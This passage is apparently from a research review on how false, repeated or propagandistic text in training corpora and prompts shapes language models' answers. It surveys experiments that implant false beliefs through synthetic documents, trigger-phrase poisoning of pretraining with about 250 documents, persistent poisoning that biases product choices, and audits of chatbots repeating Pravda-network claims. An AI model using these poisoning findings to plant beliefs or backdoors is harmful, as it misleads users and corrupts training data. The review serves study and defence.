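The share of answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. More exposure to falsehoods therefore replaced correct answers with false ones without making the models noticeably less decisive. The paper's abstract gives a false-answer rate of over 55% at "50–100%" exposure, but the detailed results support this only at 90% and 100%.

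Preferences often stayed stable for long periods of training and then switched abruptly. The changes also extended beyond the trained wording. Models invented explanations for their false answers, such as that helium has four protons. Correct answers also became rarer when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, although the models gave the specific false answer less consistently than in English. Later in training, some explanations broke down into repetitive loops, so the heaviest exposure may have damaged the models more generally.

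This experiment varied how often a claim appeared, rather than how many times one text was copied, and its training was far more concentrated than ordinary pretraining. Still, the 10% result suggests that a model rarely asserts a false claim when true statements greatly outnumber it. There may be little or no true text about an obscure event, so a fringe claim about one may be closer to the 100% case.

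### Consistent falsehoods and scattered errors

Whether a model asserts a false claim also depends on how many of the wrong answers in its training corpus are the same. Suppose a corpus has 100 correct answers to a question and 150 wrong ones. If the wrong answers are split evenly among 15 versions, each appears ten times. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 4%, so the correct answer is the most likely. If all 150 wrong answers are the same, that answer gets 60%.

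In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training gives the truth any further advantage. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch, so they had no earlier exposure to the facts. Each maths problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

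The main measure adds up the probability of every false answer the error generator could have produced:

**correct share = P(correct answer) ÷ (P(correct answer) + sum of P(false answer) over all possible false answers)**

A model that only reproduced training frequencies would score 50%.

| Model size | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million parameters | 18.6% | 46.7% |
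| 26 million | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 49.3% |
| 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

The smallest models scored low against random errors partly because they assigned probability to answers that never occurred in training. In models with 86 million parameters or more, the correct answer had a modest advantage over random errors but none over the consistent false rule. The last column compares solutions of equal length, because shorter text tends to have a higher probability.

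The model usually preferred whichever answer was more common, the correct one or one produced by a consistent false rule. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred its answer in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, that figure rose to 90%.

Krestnikov originally proposed that models favour truth because a coherent set of facts is easier to compress than a set of errors. Control experiments did not support this explanation, and Krestnikov withdrew it in the revised paper. Models also favoured the truth over one unusual false rule (55.6% to 44.4%), so consistency among errors doesn't always remove the truth's advantage. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

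The results suggest why copying could matter for news. If 300 writers independently misreport an event, they will probably disagree on names and numbers, whereas 300 scraped reposts all contain the same error and so reinforce a single alternative to the true account.

Knowing the facts beforehand may not protect a model much against false text. Churina and colleagues gave equal amounts of true and false text to models that had already learned the facts in their original pretraining. Roughly a third to a half of the models' answers were correct, and about 30% were false.

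### Repeated documents and varied documents

Copies of a text repeat both its claims and its wording. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence on whether a claim needs varied wording to influence a model. For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from a false report about a golfer to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

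The model usually began to affirm a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Less plausible claims took more training. The probability the model gave a claim beforehand predicted fairly well whether training would succeed.

The researchers then kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At the lowest setting, every document paraphrased the same description. A model trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but varied documents had a much stronger effect on indirect questions. For example, after training a model on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the researchers could ask it to estimate a bakery's equipment costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run.

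Another test used fewer documents but repeated them to keep the total amount of training constant. This made little difference for plausible claims. For one implausible claim, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

These results suggest that repetition can be enough to change a direct answer, while variety helps a claim affect related reasoning. They don't show what 300 exact copies of one article would do, because even the least varied set contained thousands of paraphrases. The researchers also trained a finished chatbot on documents designed to reinforce a claim clearly, which probably has a stronger effect than scattering news articles through pretraining data.

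The model learned a claim about equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all. If this holds in pretraining, a model could learn a claim as well from an uncredited repost as from the original article.

### When the story outlasts its details

Most of these experiments used invented claims. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) instead used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, but police had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

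Researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 misleading posts, which supplied 1.76% of its 256,000 training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected posts or neutral text, then asked all of them for summaries, opinions and public briefings. Of the 36 answers given after training on the misleading posts, 15 said that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text.

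Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13. A test that looked only for the original number would have missed more than half of the answers containing the false story.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests |
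|---|---|---|
| 24 | People charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% |
| 183 | People charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% |

The wording still conveyed the story even when the correct number appeared next to it. This case covers only one set of claims and a few dozen answers, but it is a concrete example of text influencing a model's answers without the model recalling it exactly.

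A direct question can also overstate the influence of repeated text. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about the capital of each of several countries. The models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then ran a game in which a program picked a capital from eight cards using the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of the games.

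### Repetition in a prompt

Repetition can also change an answer without any training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables describing the same fictional person, product or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a nationality or a budget, and the models had to choose between the two values. The researchers credited the tables to invented governments, newspapers, individuals or social media users, then measured:

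**source preference = P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A without sources)**

The usual order of preference was governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both governments and newspapers to either individuals or social media users.

The researchers then repeated the claim from social media and set it against a single table from a government.

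| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Source preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 points | Government |

Repeating the text had a far larger effect than adding a second source. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original preferences. For Gemma 3 4B, extra training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%.

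This experiment is only suggestive about pretraining, because the repetition was all in the prompt and the model's weights never changed. Models can also hold a claim from a prompt less firmly than one learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues had a second model argue against the false claims, prompted models often abandoned them, while models trained on documents mostly kept them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports that models abandoned prompted claims more easily when challenged, even if they had been specially trained to accept such claims.

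*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, rated statements as more truthful when they had appeared earlier in the prompt. Newer models may behave differently.

The results apply more directly to retrieval. If a search returns two reposts of one article and a single government page, the chatbot's prompt resembles the researchers' test. But the test used fictional facts, so the models could not use their own knowledge to reject a claim.

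### What 250 documents taught a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents it takes to teach a model an abnormal response to a particular trigger phrase. The Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran the study together and published it in October 2025. The number stayed nearly constant for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more text. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that 250 web pages can change a model's views, which is a much broader claim than the one it tested.

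The study did not test opinions or beliefs about the world. Almost no text in the corpus outside the planted documents contains the trigger phrase, whereas a great deal of other text discusses Ukraine or vaccines. Experiments by Churina and colleagues and by Krestnikov suggest that a claim's share of the text on its topic affects what a model asserts.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) comes closer to testing opinions. It reports that planted pretraining text made models favour a chosen product or factual answer over an alternative, without any trigger phrase. The bias survived the training that turned the models into chatbots, but it was tested only on specific pairs, not on broad political views.

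Planted documents also have to get through crawling and filtering. Earlier research on them largely ignored these steps, so *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate how much planted text gets through.

### What chatbot audits measure

Auditors who check only a chatbot's final answer can't tell whether a false claim came from training or from a web search. The experiment on disputed territories showed that retrieval alone can make answers less accurate.

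In the best-known audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The test covered 15 false narratives, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Bergmanis and colleagues cited the audit in support of their propaganda filter. The report describes the network as targeting chatbots' "retrieved data", so the 33% figure doesn't show that any model learned the claims in pretraining.

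Two months later, the figure was 24% in NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025). This doesn't necessarily show an improvement, because the 24% also includes cases where a chatbot failed to respond.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised the March audit for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some debunked claims as repeated. In April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

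All 34 citations were responses to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories or came from NewsGuard's own prompts. Broader questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. They argue that if the models had been successfully manipulated, the citations would have appeared on a wider range of questions.

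This is a reasonable explanation of the citations, but it doesn't show whether the models learned anything from Pravda text in training. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so with a Pravda link. The other 17 could have come from other websites, training data or a wrong guess. Gemini produced 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so the citations are weak evidence of where most of the false answers came from.

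An article in Lawfare argues that propagandists deliberately exploit data voids by repeating the same invented terms across many fringe sites until search engines and chatbots pick them up. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think a network targeting data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of translating pro-Kremlin posts in bulk.

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which assesses disinformation risks on news sites, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with web search (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026). GDI asked about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted but mainstream outlets barely covered, such as the supposed Russian capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims.

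| Model | Answers that repeated the claim | Of those, presented it as true | Of those, flagged or contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 28% | 60% |
| Mistral Large | 71% | 48% | 20% |

Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about 20% of its 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34%. These rates apply only to questions chosen because reliable coverage was missing. They can't be compared directly with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, because the questions, models and definitions differ.

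Claude's answer in the Volnoye example seems to have come from retrieval, since it cited Russian state media reports from July and noted that no independent confirmation had been found. Mistral was asked the same question eight times and gave four kinds of answer, ranging from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

GDI also tried excluding 191 known sites from Claude's searches. Answers with results from those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim changed little (10 and 13 of 34). Claude may have found the same claims on other sites, which would be consistent with widespread copying, or it may have relied on what it learned in training. The sample is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

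To isolate the effect of pretraining, auditors would have to turn off web search and ask about claims published before the model's training data ended. An open model would allow a stronger test, because researchers could count how many documents in its corpus support or deny each claim. They could then check whether the model repeats false claims more often when more documents support them.

### Political content in open corpora

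In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) gathered evidence on models' general outlook by comparing ordinary political text in open corpora with the answers of the models trained on it. They sampled each corpus and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
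|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining mix | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, late pretraining mix | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile, deduplicated (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.5 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

They also measured each corpus's position on eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection:

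**position = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)**

The study measured the models' positions using 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. The models were asked about each statement 2,160 times with varied wording. The correlation between a model's positions and those of its training data averaged 0.88. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers.

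The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Each calculation uses only eight issues, and the four pretraining corpora had nearly the same positions (average correlation 0.96). Falcon's answers would therefore probably correlate almost as well with Olmo's training data as with its own. The comparison can't show that a model follows its own training corpus in particular, and the researchers say it doesn't show causation.

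The study also doesn't count copies, and most of the political text it describes is mainstream. Its results are consistent with the idea that positions common in training text become common in a model's answers, but they provide no direct evidence about republished fringe text.

### What post-training hides

Post-training turns a base model into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations and comparisons of better and worse answers. It could hide, strengthen or reverse a view the model learned from web text.

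The Olmo 3 models that Ceron and colleagues tested leaned the same way politically before and after post-training. The post-training data contained less political text than the pretraining data but leaned further left, so post-training was unlikely to reverse the models' positions.

Other models gave more neutral answers after post-training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared the political answers of base and post-trained versions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen.

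Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences. Given an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the foundation's own voice. The post-trained version described the foundation from the outside and listed its positions. Tam found that such neutrality can leave partisan patterns inside a model.

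Tam also used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the post-trained model's internal values that separates Republican from Democratic text. Post-training reduced the spread of the 84 sentences along this direction more than fourfold, but the direction remained. In earlier work, shifting the post-trained model's internal values along it made the model write more partisan text. The comparison with the base model is less certain because Tam derived the direction only from the post-trained model.

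A chatbot's balanced answer therefore doesn't prove that its training text had no political effect. The form of the question also affects the answer. Tam points out that many studies that found models to be left-leaning made them choose between agreeing and disagreeing, whereas her sentences allowed a balanced reply.

Attitudes learned in pretraining can also survive post-training, which deliberately shapes a chatbot's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* found that models pretrained on different kinds of writing about AI still behaved differently after post-training. Further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code left the differences largely intact. These experiments concerned AI behaviour, so fringe political text might not have equally lasting effects.

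Correcting a false claim can also have uneven results. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and retrained them on true statements. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training, correction restored the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But accuracy in the card game was only 10.8%, compared with 88.4% for models never trained on the false statements. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.
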